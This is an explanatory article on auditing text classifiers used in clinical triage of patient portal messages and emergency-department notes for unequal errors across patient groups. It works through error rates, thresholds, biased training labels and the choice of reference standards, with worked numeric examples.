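# Auditing Text Classifiers in Clinical Triage and Diagnosis for Unequal Errors Between Patient Groups

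## How text classifiers are used in triage and how their errors harm patients

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do most of it, at the entrance of an emergency department, on telephone advice lines and, increasingly, by reading patients' messages in an inbox. A text classifier is software that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. In triage, the text may be a patient's message or a nurse's note, and the category may be "urgent", "medication refill", a level on a triage scale or a suspected condition. Because the category affects whom staff see first, a wrong one can delay care for someone who is seriously ill. Auditing a classifier for unequal errors means checking whether such mistakes affect some groups of patients more than others.

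Much of the demand for these tools comes from patient portal messages, which patients send to a care team through the health system's website or app. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026), an account of a study of records from more than 2,000 US hospitals, reports that annual messages per active patient grew 153%, from 0.99 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025. Office visits also rose, so the messages added to existing work. About 37% of patients in the least socially vulnerable quarter sent messages, compared with 25% in the most vulnerable quarter. A message classifier can speed up care only for patients who send messages, so some of the inequality exists before the classifier is used.

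### One portal message, from sending to reply

A patient who writes, "I'm having weakness and I can't move my arm," may be having a stroke and may not know how little time there is to reach an emergency room. Khang Nguyen, a physician executive in Southern California, gives this example message in The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*.

Patients make the first decisions when they write instead of calling an ambulance, choose which symptoms to mention and, in some portals, choose whether to mark the message as urgent. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes a Southern California study in which patients' own urgency reports were accurate only 44% of the time.

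Without a classifier, staff decide how to handle each patient message. At the Mass General Brigham practices studied in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, nurses, medical assistants and administrative staff screen messages addressed to a primary care clinician, then either answer or forward them. In many clinics, messages first enter a shared pool, where those about symptoms wait among refill requests until someone opens them. According to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026), a nurse or assistant then decides what to do with each message within seconds and with little clinical context.

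A classifier labels each message before any person reads it. The health system's rules then use the label to set the message's place in the queue or its recipient. A nurse opens the message and decides whether to phone the patient, send the patient to an emergency department, forward the message or reply. A clinician who receives the message decides on treatment. The classifier determines only the order or the recipient, but its mistakes are hard to catch because the nurse who would notice them reaches the message late.

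*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) points out that fixed classes order a queue only weakly. If fifty messages are correctly marked "urgent", the labels don't show which of them to read first. The paper instead proposes comparing messages in pairs to build a ranking.

Some messages never reach the software. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes a Stanford pilot in which a large language model (LLM), a general text model that follows written instructions, sorted messages into four categories. The pilot excluded messages in languages other than English, messages with attachments and messages that someone else sent on the patient's behalf. An audit that starts from the classifier's output would not include the patients whose messages were excluded.

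### One emergency arrival, from the door to a bed

Suppose the same patient walks into an emergency department. A triage nurse asks what is wrong, measures vital signs, types a short note and assigns a priority. More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) for this, a five-level scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) is the scale's current manual. The nurse works through four questions:

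- Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
- Is this a high-risk situation, or does the patient have new confusion or severe pain or distress? If so, the level is normally 2.
- How many kinds of resource will the patient need? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more point to level 3. Laboratory tests, scans and intravenous fluids count. Oral medicines, splints and crutches do not.
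- Are the vital signs of a patient heading for level 3 dangerous? If so, the nurse considers level 2.

For a patient who suddenly cannot move an arm, the nurse's assessment should stop at the high-risk question. The triage level then determines who waits, and a physician decides on tests and treatment. A text classifier would read the nurse's note, often along with the vital signs, and suggest a level or flag a condition, which the nurse would accept or override. Published experience with such tools is still limited. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included six studies from 2020 to 2025, with between 146 and 22,272 patients each, and only some of the tools processed language.

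Nurses already make many errors in the triage decisions that a classifier would assist. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the assigned triage levels with what happened afterwards in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals. They counted a visit as undertriaged if the nurse rated the patient as less urgent than the condition warranted, for example if a level 3 patient went on to need one of a list of critical interventions, and as overtriaged if the nurse rated the patient as more urgent. By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. The undertriage rate is low partly because most visitors to an emergency department are not critically ill and so cannot be missed in this way. Nurses using the index identified 66% of the patients who were critically ill.

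This is a harsh test because it judges triage decisions in hindsight, and some patients get worse after triage. The errors also varied with patients' characteristics, which matters for any classifier that learns from nurses' past decisions.

### From text to a score, and from a score to an action

Most classifiers in use belong to one of two types, which an auditor has to examine differently.

Developers fine-tune a general language model by showing it thousands of labeled messages and adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The model then converts the words of a new message into a long list of numbers and combines them into a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Someone must choose a threshold and decide what happens to messages that score above it. For example, *Utilizing artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (Shah,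 Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool the team built at UCLA that gives every primary care message a risk score and moves any message above 0.5 to the top of the staff's queue. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the urgent messages but also cause more false alarms.

A prompted LLM does not need this training round. Staff write an instruction that defines the categories, sometimes with a few worked examples (a "few-shot" prompt), and the model returns a label. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages*, used this method to fill the "Topic" column of cancer clinicians' inboxes. Often the model returns no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. The cut-off then depends on the wording of the instruction, and changing a sentence or the model version can move it unintentionally.

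This difference affects where an auditor should look for the source of errors. A fine-tuned model takes on whatever bias its training labels contain. A prompted model's output depends on its instruction, its examples and the general text it was trained on, which a hospital cannot inspect. Both types need testing against independent judgements of which messages were urgent. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, ran both types on the same 2,000 messages from Medicaid patients and found none accurate enough to use without clinicians' review.

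### Tools in use, and what their developers measured

At Emory, Anderson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on about 40,000 labelled messages and then used it to route 469 conversations as they arrived. Cheng (2025) summarised the study, which appeared in NEJM AI, in *Natural language processing (NLP) model sped up patient message management*. A prospective trial like this is better evidence of a tool's effect on work than a test on old messages, because staff act on the labels. But 469 conversations are a weak basis for comparing patient groups. If 5% of them were urgent, there would be about 23 urgent conversations, and a group that sent a tenth of the messages would account for two or three, too few to estimate a miss rate.

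Kaiser Permanente Northern California's Desktop Medicine program uses models trained on more than 20,000 messages that experienced triage nurses had annotated. In *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024) reported that, of 4.7 million messages over five months of 2023, the models attached at least one label to 77.6% and marked 7.6%, or 359,144, as "emergent" for expedited review. Regional staff resolved 31.9% of the messages they evaluated before these reached a physician's own inbox. Medical assistants and teleservice representatives resolved 21.4% of the total, physicians 7.2% and pharmacists 3.3%, according to Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Algorithm can label messages to physicians to streamline review process*.

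These figures measure workload. Liu and colleagues reported neither the accuracy of the labels nor any errors by patient group, so readers cannot tell from their paper how many "emergent" labels were right, or how many of the million or so unlabeled messages were emergencies. A comparison by language looks feasible, though, because the system labeled 29,120 messages as having non-English content.

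Southern California Permanente Medical Group, a separate organisation within Kaiser Permanente, introduced its Smart Messaging Tool in March 2023. The tool sorts messages by topic and prioritises the most acute ones. Its developers analysed more than 3 million messages from over a million patients and found that the tool was 81% accurate, compared with 44% for patients' own reports of urgency. The time to deal with high-acuity messages fell from 22 hours to 5. TechTarget describes this as the time to respond, but The Permanente Federation describes it as only the time for clinicians to receive and read the message. The group also introduced a central hub of clinicians to handle messages, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software. Neither account gives errors by patient group, although a million patients would be enough for most comparisons.

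Health systems with smaller deployments have reported similar results. After NYU Langone added an acuity column to its nurses' inbox, the median time to read a high-acuity message outside business hours fell from 66 to 22 minutes, according to *Developing artificial intelligence to help prioritise patient portal messages*. At Duke's endocrinology service, an LLM labels each message before a nurse opens it. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that average turnaround fell from about three days to one, and is working on software that would route simple administrative messages automatically. Nurses would then lose the chance they now have to correct a wrong label before the message is routed.

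These health systems needed speed, which is easy to measure. But the median wait for "high-acuity" messages can fall by two thirds while messages that the tool failed to flag wait as long as before, because the median may include only those that the tool flagged. Whether it does depends on who decided which messages counted as high-acuity.

### Counting the errors

The UCLA pilot is a useful worked example because Shah and colleagues published several measures at once: accuracy of 99%, sensitivity of 75%, specificity of 99% and precision of 52%. Together these imply that about 1.4% of the messages were high-risk. Applied to 10,000 messages, the rates give roughly these counts:

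| | Truly high-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 105 | 99 | 204 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 9,761 | 9,796 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

The 35 high-risk messages that the tool left in the ordinary queue are false negatives. The 99 harmless ones that it moved to the top are false positives. The usual measures divide these counts by different totals:

- The false negative rate is the share of truly urgent patients whom the tool misses: 35 of 140, or 25%. Sensitivity is the remaining 75%.
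- The false positive rate is the share of non-urgent patients whom the tool flags: 99 of 9,860, or 1%. Specificity is the remaining 99%.
- Positive predictive value, which Shah and colleagues call precision, is the share of flagged patients who are truly urgent: 105 of 204, or about 52%.
- Accuracy is the share of all messages that the tool labelled correctly: 9,866 of 10,000, or 98.7%.

When urgent cases are rare, a classifier's accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are. A program that flagged nothing would be right about 9,860 messages, an accuracy of 98.6%. The UCLA tool has almost the same accuracy, although it is far more useful because it finds three quarters of the high-risk messages.

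Positive predictive value also depends on how common urgent cases are, so a value measured in a test may not hold in a clinic. Nguyen and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 84.5% for their cancer inbox, using a sample annotated by clinicians. Their figures are consistent with a sample in which about 42% of messages were urgent, where about 82% of flagged messages would be urgent. If only 4% of messages were urgent, close to the share they report as labelled urgent (433 of 10,683), the positive predictive value would fall to about 21% at the same sensitivity and specificity, and a nurse would open about five flagged messages for each urgent one.

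A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, of 200 messages with a score of 0.2, about 40 should turn out to be urgent. Calibration has to be checked using the scores themselves, because a table of counts does not include them. Poor calibration can lead to unequal treatment even when the same threshold applies to everyone. If a model scores one group's urgent messages too low, perhaps because those patients describe symptoms in words that were rare in the training data, more of those messages will fall below the threshold.

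### Why a missed case usually costs more than a false alarm

A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time and slightly delays other people's messages, but a missed urgent message can leave a patient with a stroke waiting overnight. Let *p* be the probability that a message is urgent, *M* the harm from missing an urgent message and *A* the harm from a false alarm. Leaving the message in the ordinary queue has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Flagging therefore has the lower expected harm whenever *p* is above the threshold *A* / (*A* + *M*).

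The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally harmful and 0.05 if a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 on a well-calibrated score therefore treats missing an emergency as no worse than an unnecessary review. UCLA used 0.5, although Shah and colleagues concluded that such tools should aim for sensitivity. The Southern California developers instead set their models to "tolerate higher false-positive rates for high-acuity labels" and accepted lower scores on conventional measures.

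One screening setup in the study by Basu and colleagues caught 85.5% of the hazards that physicians had identified, but for every 1,000 messages, it flagged 729 and missed 12 hazards. When nearly three quarters of an inbox goes to the top, the messages are barely prioritized, and staff who see mostly false alarms may stop taking the flag seriously.

The harm from a missed case also depends on what other safeguards could catch it. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 emergency patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses. Among patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, those who were undertriaged waited 46 minutes for a scan order, compared with 37 for those triaged correctly, and spent about an hour longer in the department. Estimates of the death rate for the most dangerous of these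 tears range from 0.5% to 2% per hour after symptoms begin. For bleeding around the brain, undertriage delayed the scan order by only 2.4 minutes, which may not matter clinically, but delayed orders for blood pressure medicine by 33 minutes. (The article's abstract swaps this medication delay with the one for aortic tears.) For one severe type of heart attack, the difference was under a minute.

The authors attribute the heart attack finding to a practice at all 21 departments, where nurses performed a rapid electrocardiogram on patients with possible cardiac symptoms, whatever their triage level. The study is observational, and undertriaged patients may have had less obvious symptoms that would have slowed their care anyway. Still, it gives auditors a practical reason to examine what happens to patients the tool misses, as well as the miss rate. An inbox seldom has a safeguard like the electrocardiogram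 to catch those patients.

### How good overall accuracy can hide a group's misses

If 500 of the 10,000 messages in the table came from patients who write in a second language, and high-risk messages were as common among them as among everyone else, they would have sent 7 of the 140 high-risk messages. If the tool missed 5 of those 7 and 30 of the other 133, its false negative rate would be 71% for these patients and 23% for everyone else. The totals in the table would be unchanged, and overall accuracy would still be 98.7%.

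Computing accuracy separately for the group barely helps. With 5 false alarms among its 493 harmless messages, the tool would be right about 490 of the group's 500, or 98%. Accuracy stays high because harmless messages far outnumber urgent ones in the group, as they do in the whole inbox. Only the false negative rate among the group's urgent patients reveals the problem, and here that rate is based on seven people.

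Overall error rates also hide differences between groups in real data. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of nurses' triage in 74,564 behavioral health visits, found undertriage in 8.5% of all visits but in 10.4% of those by families who preferred Spanish. Because these families made only about 4% of the visits, the overall rate would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points if their rate had been the same as the 8.3% for English-speaking families.

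## Checking the labels the classifier learned from

To calculate a false negative rate, an auditor needs to know which patients were truly urgent, but usually has only labels, the answers attached to the examples used to train or score a classifier. For triage tools, these labels are often decisions that nurses and other staff made during ordinary work, or judgments that nurses made later for the developers. If those people missed urgent patients more often in one group than in another, the labels include those mistakes, which then count as correct answers.

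Suppose each of two groups contains 100 truly urgent patients, and nurses marked 90 urgent in group A and 75 in group B. A classifier that copies the nurses perfectly gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truly urgent patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients whom nurses marked urgent | 90 | 75 |
| Tool's misses, scored against the nurses' labels | 0 | 0 |
| Tool's misses, scored against patients' true condition | 10 | 25 |

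The tool misses 10% of urgent patients in group A and 25% in group B, but scoring it against the labels shows no errors in either group.

The same labels would also make a better classifier look worse. A second classifier might find 90 of the urgent patients in each group, including everyone the nurses marked as urgent. In group B, it would flag 15 urgent patients whom the nurses overlooked, and these would count as false alarms under the labels. An auditor who trusted the labels would report that the second classifier flags group B too readily.

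However, a trained model does not copy every mistake. Training moves the score for a given kind of message toward the share of such messages labeled "urgent". If all 200 urgent messages looked alike to the software and the nurses' 35 misses fell among them at random, 165 of the 200 would carry the label. The model would score each message at about 0.83, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag them all, including the 35 that the nurses missed. The model learns the nurses' mistakes when they follow a pattern in its input. If most of the 25 overlooked patients in group B had written only a few words, the model would learn to give very short messages low scores. This could happen even if the model never received a patient's race or language.

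An auditor therefore needs to know whether staff treated the groups differently and whether anything in the text correlates with that difference. Past decisions are just as unreliable for scoring a prompted LLM.

### Unequal responses to patients' messages

Two large studies of how staff handle messages come from the same health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The first, *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein et al., 2025), covered 1.27 million message threads from 2021. Care teams answered 68.5% of White patients' threads within one business day, compared with 65.7% of Black patients' and 63.9% of Hispanic patients'. The difference by preferred language was larger, with 68.4% for English and 58.0% for Spanish.

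Much of this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for patients' other characteristics, their zip codes, the clinic and the time the message was sent. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 2.8 percentage points to 1.1, the gap between Hispanic and White patients from 4.6 to 1.1, and the gap between Spanish and English from 10.4 to 4.1. Also adjusting for the topic of the message changed little. This suggests that some patients waited longer because their clinics had fewer staff or slower routines, not because someone judged their messages less important. The distinction matters to an auditor because a model trained on response times from all the clinics could learn to treat slow responses at a poorly staffed clinic as a sign of low urgency.

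Mitchell Tang and colleagues (2026) then analyzed 3,619,390 message threads that 511,020 adults sent between 2021 and 2023 to look for the reasons behind such gaps. *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that care teams responded to 77.5% of threads, but the clinician the patient had addressed responded to only 32.0%. After the researchers adjusted for patients' health, the practice, the clinician and the time of sending, Black patients were 1.1 percentage points less likely than White patients to get any response and 3.7 points less likely to get one from the clinician they had addressed.

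The researchers used software to analyze about 990,000 of the English-language threads. They sorted the content of each thread into 20 topics and measured its style by word count, reading level, sentiment, punctuation, polite wording and how the message opened. They then calculated how much of each gap was associated with differences in content and how much with differences in style. Content accounted for 5.7% of the gap in intended-clinician responses between Black and White patients, and style for 48.0%. Style also accounted for 60.5% of the gap between patients with a high school education and college graduates, and for 42.8% of the gap between Medicaid and commercially insured patients.

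Some of the differences were large. Clinicians answered 38.7% of messages that opened with their last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. They answered 49.7% of threads with 200 or more words, but 21.0% of messages with 25 words or fewer. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor*, Tang links these patterns to time pressure on triage staff.

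This design cannot show that style caused the difference, because the study observed messages as patients wrote them and described their content with only 20 broad topics. Two messages about chest pain fall under the same topic even if one gives its onset, severity and spread in 200 words and the other says "chest hurts again". The study treats word count as style, but it also reflects how much clinical information the patient supplied. Other style features may reflect content too. Messages containing "please" reached the intended clinician less often, perhaps because people use the word in routine requests. The researchers reply that the pattern held across topics and patient groups, which makes an unmeasured cause less likely. An experiment that gave staff the same clinical request in different styles would be a stronger test.

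The study also did not establish which messages needed a physician. Physicians answered only 19.6% of refill requests, and a nurse who answers one has probably handled it correctly. The 3.7-point gap is evidence of unequal handling, but an unknown part of it consists of errors. The two studies also share several authors, a health system and a year of data, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The finding is still a warning to developers, because whether a physician replied is an easy label to extract from an inbox, and a classifier trained on it would learn the effects of greetings and message length along with those of medical need.

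### Unequal triage in emergency departments

Emergency department records offer more evidence on errors because they show what happened to patients after triage. In a study of 5.3 million Californian visits, Sax and colleagues found that nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of White patients'. After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses, neighborhood, hospital and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage than White patients. Nurses were apparently less accurate about Black patients in both directions, rather than rating all of them slightly too low. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* likewise found that, among children with behavioral health symptoms, undertriage was more likely for Black and Hispanic children than for White children after adjustment.

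Sax and colleagues judged each triage decision by the care that followed, which may itself be unequal. They counted a visit at level 2 or 3 as overtriaged if the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests or scans. If physicians ordered fewer tests for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, some correctly triaged Black patients would appear overtriaged. Some undertriaged Black patients at levels 4 and 5 would appear correctly triaged, so the true gap in undertriage would be larger than the measured one. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* found that, among patients whom emergency departments sent home, Black patients were less likely than White patients to have had the tests associated with their diagnosis.

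Other data show the opposite pattern. Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, analyzed 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments. Black and Hispanic patients tended to receive less acute triage scores than White patients, yet physicians evaluated them more intensively for the same main symptoms, as measured by the work units used in billing. The simplest explanation is that physicians found more cause for concern than the triage nurses had. But a physician may also do more for a patient who has no regular doctor and few past records. Because care after triage can be unequal in either direction, an auditor who uses it as a standard has to check the pattern at the hospital being audited.

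If bias in judgment contributes to these gaps, they should be wider where staff have more discretion. One Boston emergency department has two kinds of alert that allow this comparison. Staff call a "trigger" when a patient meets set criteria, such as abnormal vital signs or stroke symptoms. They can call a "priority assessment" simply because a patient worries them. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* (Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two across 93,728 visits. Black patients had 12% lower odds of a trigger than White patients and 28% lower odds of a priority assessment. Patients who preferred a language other than English showed no overall difference in triggers but had 15% lower odds of a priority assessment.

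Biased discretion would produce this pattern, but the study does not rule out other explanations. It did not adjust for vital signs, symptoms or other illnesses, and Black patients may have been less ill on arrival. That could lower the rates of both alerts, though not necessarily by the same amount. The study did adjust for the ESI level, which hides part of the inequality if nurses assign that level unequally.

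Randomized experiments avoid most of these problems. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment with four triage cases, each filmed three times, with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor in turn. Each of the 191 nurses saw one randomly chosen version of each case. The symptoms were the same in all three versions, and the correct triage level came from the ESI handbook, so differences in illness or later care could not explain a gap in the results. The nurses undertriaged 18% of the cases with White actors, 22% with Black actors and 24% with Hispanic actors.

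Those raw differences could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 68% higher for Hispanic actors than for White actors (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 182% higher) and 53% higher for Black actors than for White actors (9% lower to 156% higher). Of the studies here, this design comes closest to isolating the effect of a patient's apparent ethnicity on the nurse's decision, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish the size of that effect. Only 24% of the invited nurses took part, those who did knew they were answering a survey, and the actors may have differed in how ill they looked.

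### A language model trained to imitate triage nurses

None of these studies tests whether software picks up such differences from nurses' decisions. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* by training a model to imitate nurses. They fine-tuned an LLM on half of 144,888 adult visits to the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital to predict the triage level the nurse had assigned. On the other half, the model's agreement with the nurses was 0.72, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Published figures for agreement between human experts range from 0.61 to 0.81.

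A second LLM then rewrote each test record with the patient's sex switched, changing the sex field, pronouns and other gendered words. The researchers instructed it to leave the symptoms and history unchanged. They had already excluded cases such as pregnancy, where a switch would make no sense. Two of the researchers checked 500 rewritten records and judged none to be a failure.

Switching the sex changed the predicted level in 8.4% of pairs, and most of the changes cancelled out. When male records became female, 4.9% moved to a less urgent level and 3.6% to a more urgent one. Across all pairs, the female version was rated less urgent more often than the male version, by 1.1 percentage points. The average difference was about a hundredth of a triage level. In a repeat with records from a Boston hospital, the difference was 2.2 points, but 28% of pairs changed level, and the text came from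 discharge notes, which clinicians write after triage.

The researchers also retrained the model on the Boston records after removing every reference to sex. The gap between men's and women's average predicted levels, previously 0.033 of a level, almost vanished, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly. In this dataset, the model could predict triage levels without the patient's sex and did not reproduce the gap from other details. However, equal averages do not establish equal accuracy, because if men in these records really were somewhat sicker, a model that rated both sexes alike could miss more of the men who needed urgent care.

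The study shows that a model trained on nurses' decisions can respond to a patient's sex when the rest of the record stays the same. It is much weaker evidence about the nurses, because they could see the patients, while the model was trained only on the records. Suppose that, among patients with similar notes, the men more often looked pale or distressed. Nurses would rightly rate those men as more urgent, and the model, which has no information about how anyone looked, would learn to associate the word "male" with greater urgency. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that average differences in illness between men and women cannot explain their result, because both versions of a pair describe the same case. Their argument holds for illness that the record describes, but not for signs that nurses acted on and never wrote down.

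One of the study's own checks gives another reason for caution. When the researchers removed the sex field and switched the patient's sex only in the wording of the notes, predictions moved toward greater urgency both from male to female (by a net 10.3 percentage points) and from female to male (by 12.3). An effect of sex should reverse when the switch reverses, so something else, perhaps the rewriting or the missing field, must have caused these shifts, which were about ten times as large as the main result. The researchers present their method as a way to generate hypotheses and propose that clinicians who do not know the patient's sex triage the same notes again.

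### Choosing a reference standard

If past decisions are suspect, an auditor needs a reference standard, the best available judgment of the right answer, made independently of the tool. Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that triage has no agreed gold standard. Every candidate is to some extent a proxy, something measured in place of what matters, and a poor proxy can do great harm. In the best-known case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019, US health systems selected patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted medical spending as a proxy for illness. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

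Triage has several possible standards, each with its own weakness:

| Standard | Main advantage | How it can misjudge a group |
|---|---|---|
| Independent clinician review | Works for any message or note, even if no outcome is on record | Reviewers may share the staff's biases and cannot see what the text leaves out |
| Hospital admission | Exists for every emergency visit | Physicians may admit equally ill patients at different rates |
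| Intensive care | Marks severe illness | Is rare, and misses patients whom prompt treatment kept out of intensive care |
| Death | Does not depend on a clinician's opinion | Is rarer still, and reflects later care as well as urgency |
| Later diagnosis | Is specific about what was wrong | Usually exists only if someone ordered the right test |

Most portal messages lead to no admission or test that could confirm the label, so clinician review is often the only practical way to check it. Reviewers should not see the original decision or the tool's output. Hiding the patient's race and sex also helps, but reviewers still see the message's greeting, spelling and length, which may have influenced the staff who first handled it. The full medical record would supply facts that a brief message left out, but it would also show how the case ended, and reviewers might then blame the tool for missing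 something nobody could have known from the message. An auditor can have reviewers judge the message alone first, and then again with the record, to separate what the message showed from what the record adds.

Models are often trained to predict hospital admission. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) trained one model with patients' race and one without it, using emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) used records from the same hospital to pair Black and White patients of the same age and sex with the same main complaint and triage score. Physicians admitted 37.7% of the White patients and 35.0% of the Black patients. The matching did not cover everything that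 affects admission, so the gap does not prove unequal treatment. If unequal treatment explains part of the gap, removing race from a model's inputs would not fix the problem, because the labels would still record some sick Black patients as not needing admission.

The same concern applies to data on children. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) found that, after adjustment, the odds of an "emergent" triage score were 30% lower for Black children than for White children. Black children were also less likely to be admitted, even when nurses had rated them emergent. An auditor who checked those triage scores against admissions would be comparing two decisions that may both be biased, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the scores were correct.

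Intensive care and death depend less on opinion, but they are rare. At the hospitals Sax and colleagues studied, 1.3% of emergency patients went to intensive care, so a small group may have only a handful of cases. Treatment also affects both outcomes. A patient with a severe infection who gets antibiotics within the hour may never need intensive care, and would then count as non-urgent. If one group receives slower treatment after triage, more of its patients will deteriorate, and the tool will appear to have missed more urgent cases in that group than it did.

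Sax and colleagues reduced these problems by combining many signs of serious illness, including critical medicines, procedures, intensive care and death. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the computed result agreed with it in 96% of cases. The disagreements mostly involved severe pain, long consultations and psychosocial difficulties, which the records captured poorly. The error rate also depends on which medicines count as critical, and the gap between groups may too. Among level 3 patients who counted as undertriaged because they received one of these medicines, about half had received concentrated glucose, a treatment for low blood sugar.

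Even the direction of a gap can depend on the standard. In California, women had a 19% lower risk of undertriage than men when triage was judged by the care patients later received. In the Bordeaux experiment, the model tended to predict lower urgency for the female version of a record. Both results can be correct, since the first compares nurses' decisions with later care and the second compares a model's predictions for two versions of a record. Auditors who report a difference between groups should therefore state which standard they used, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second standard that has different weaknesses. A gap that appears in both blinded clinician review and later outcomes is hard to attribute to a weakness in either standard.

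### Outcomes known only for patients who had a test

Even a later diagnosis, which looks like the most objective standard, can miss disease, because most diagnoses require a test that someone has to order. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an example from diabetes, using a survey that recorded both people's blood test results and whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. Risk scores built on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk for every racial group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, who may have had less access to a doctor. Combining the blood tests with the diagnoses gave a better label, but this was possible only because the survey had blood results for people without a diagnosis. Hospital records often lack those results.

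Developers commonly fill such gaps by counting patients without a test result as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, 2022) uses the term "disparate censorship" for differences in testing rates between groups. When two groups are equally at risk, more of the sick patients in the less-tested group are recorded as healthy. In the matched visits at the Boston hospital, Chang and colleagues found that 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, the test for infection in the bloodstream. If infection were equally common in both groups and the tests equally likely to find it, the records would show about 8% fewer infections among Black patients. The bias can also run the other way, since Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage (19.3% compared with 17.2%).

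Missing measurements can bias a standard in a way that is harder to notice. The study of children's behavioral health visits counted a pain score of 7 or more as a sign that a level 3 rating was too low, and it treated children with no recorded score as not having severe pain. If nurses asked some families about pain less often, perhaps because no interpreter was available, the standard would miss undertriage of those families' children.

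Leaving out untested patients does not solve the problem, because clinicians choose whom to test using information that the model lacks. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that a model trained only on tested patients can rank untested patients in reverse order. The study used electrocardiograms, not text, but a triage note also leaves out some of what the clinician saw.

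An example with invented numbers shows how the reversal happens. Suppose 5% of patients have a heart condition that never shows on an ECG, including 50 of 1,000 patients whose ECGs look reassuring. Physicians test 45 of these 50, because other signs alarm them, and only 95 of the 950 without the condition. The condition is then present in 45 of the 140 tested patients, or 32%, and in 5 of the 860 untested patients, or 0.6%. In general, if physicians test a fraction *a* of patients with the condition and a fraction *b* of those without it, the odds of having it are *a*/*b* times as high among tested patients as before the split, and (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) times as high among untested patients. Here *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1.

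Physicians test 90% of patients with an alarming ECG, whether or not they have the hidden condition. Besides those with the hidden condition, another 20% of this group have a disease that the ECG does show. About 25% of the tested patients in the group are ill. A model trained only on tested patients will therefore predict a higher risk of illness for patients with a reassuring ECG (32%) than for those with an alarming one (25%). Among untested patients, the true rates are 0.6% for a reassuring ECG and 25% for an alarming one.

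Schubert and colleagues found signs of this reversal in real data. They trained three models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, to predict who would then need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Given one patient who had the procedure and one who did not, the models ranked the first higher 74% to 77% of the time. The researchers then checked the models' scores for patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test against deaths and other major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The models ranked a patient who had such an event above one who did not only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. The comparison is imperfect because the scores were checked against different outcomes in the two groups, and a cardiac event within 30 days does not always mean that physicians missed a diagnosis. But models trained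 on types of heart attack that ECGs show clearly still ranked untested patients correctly 68% to 71% of the time, which supports the proposed explanation.

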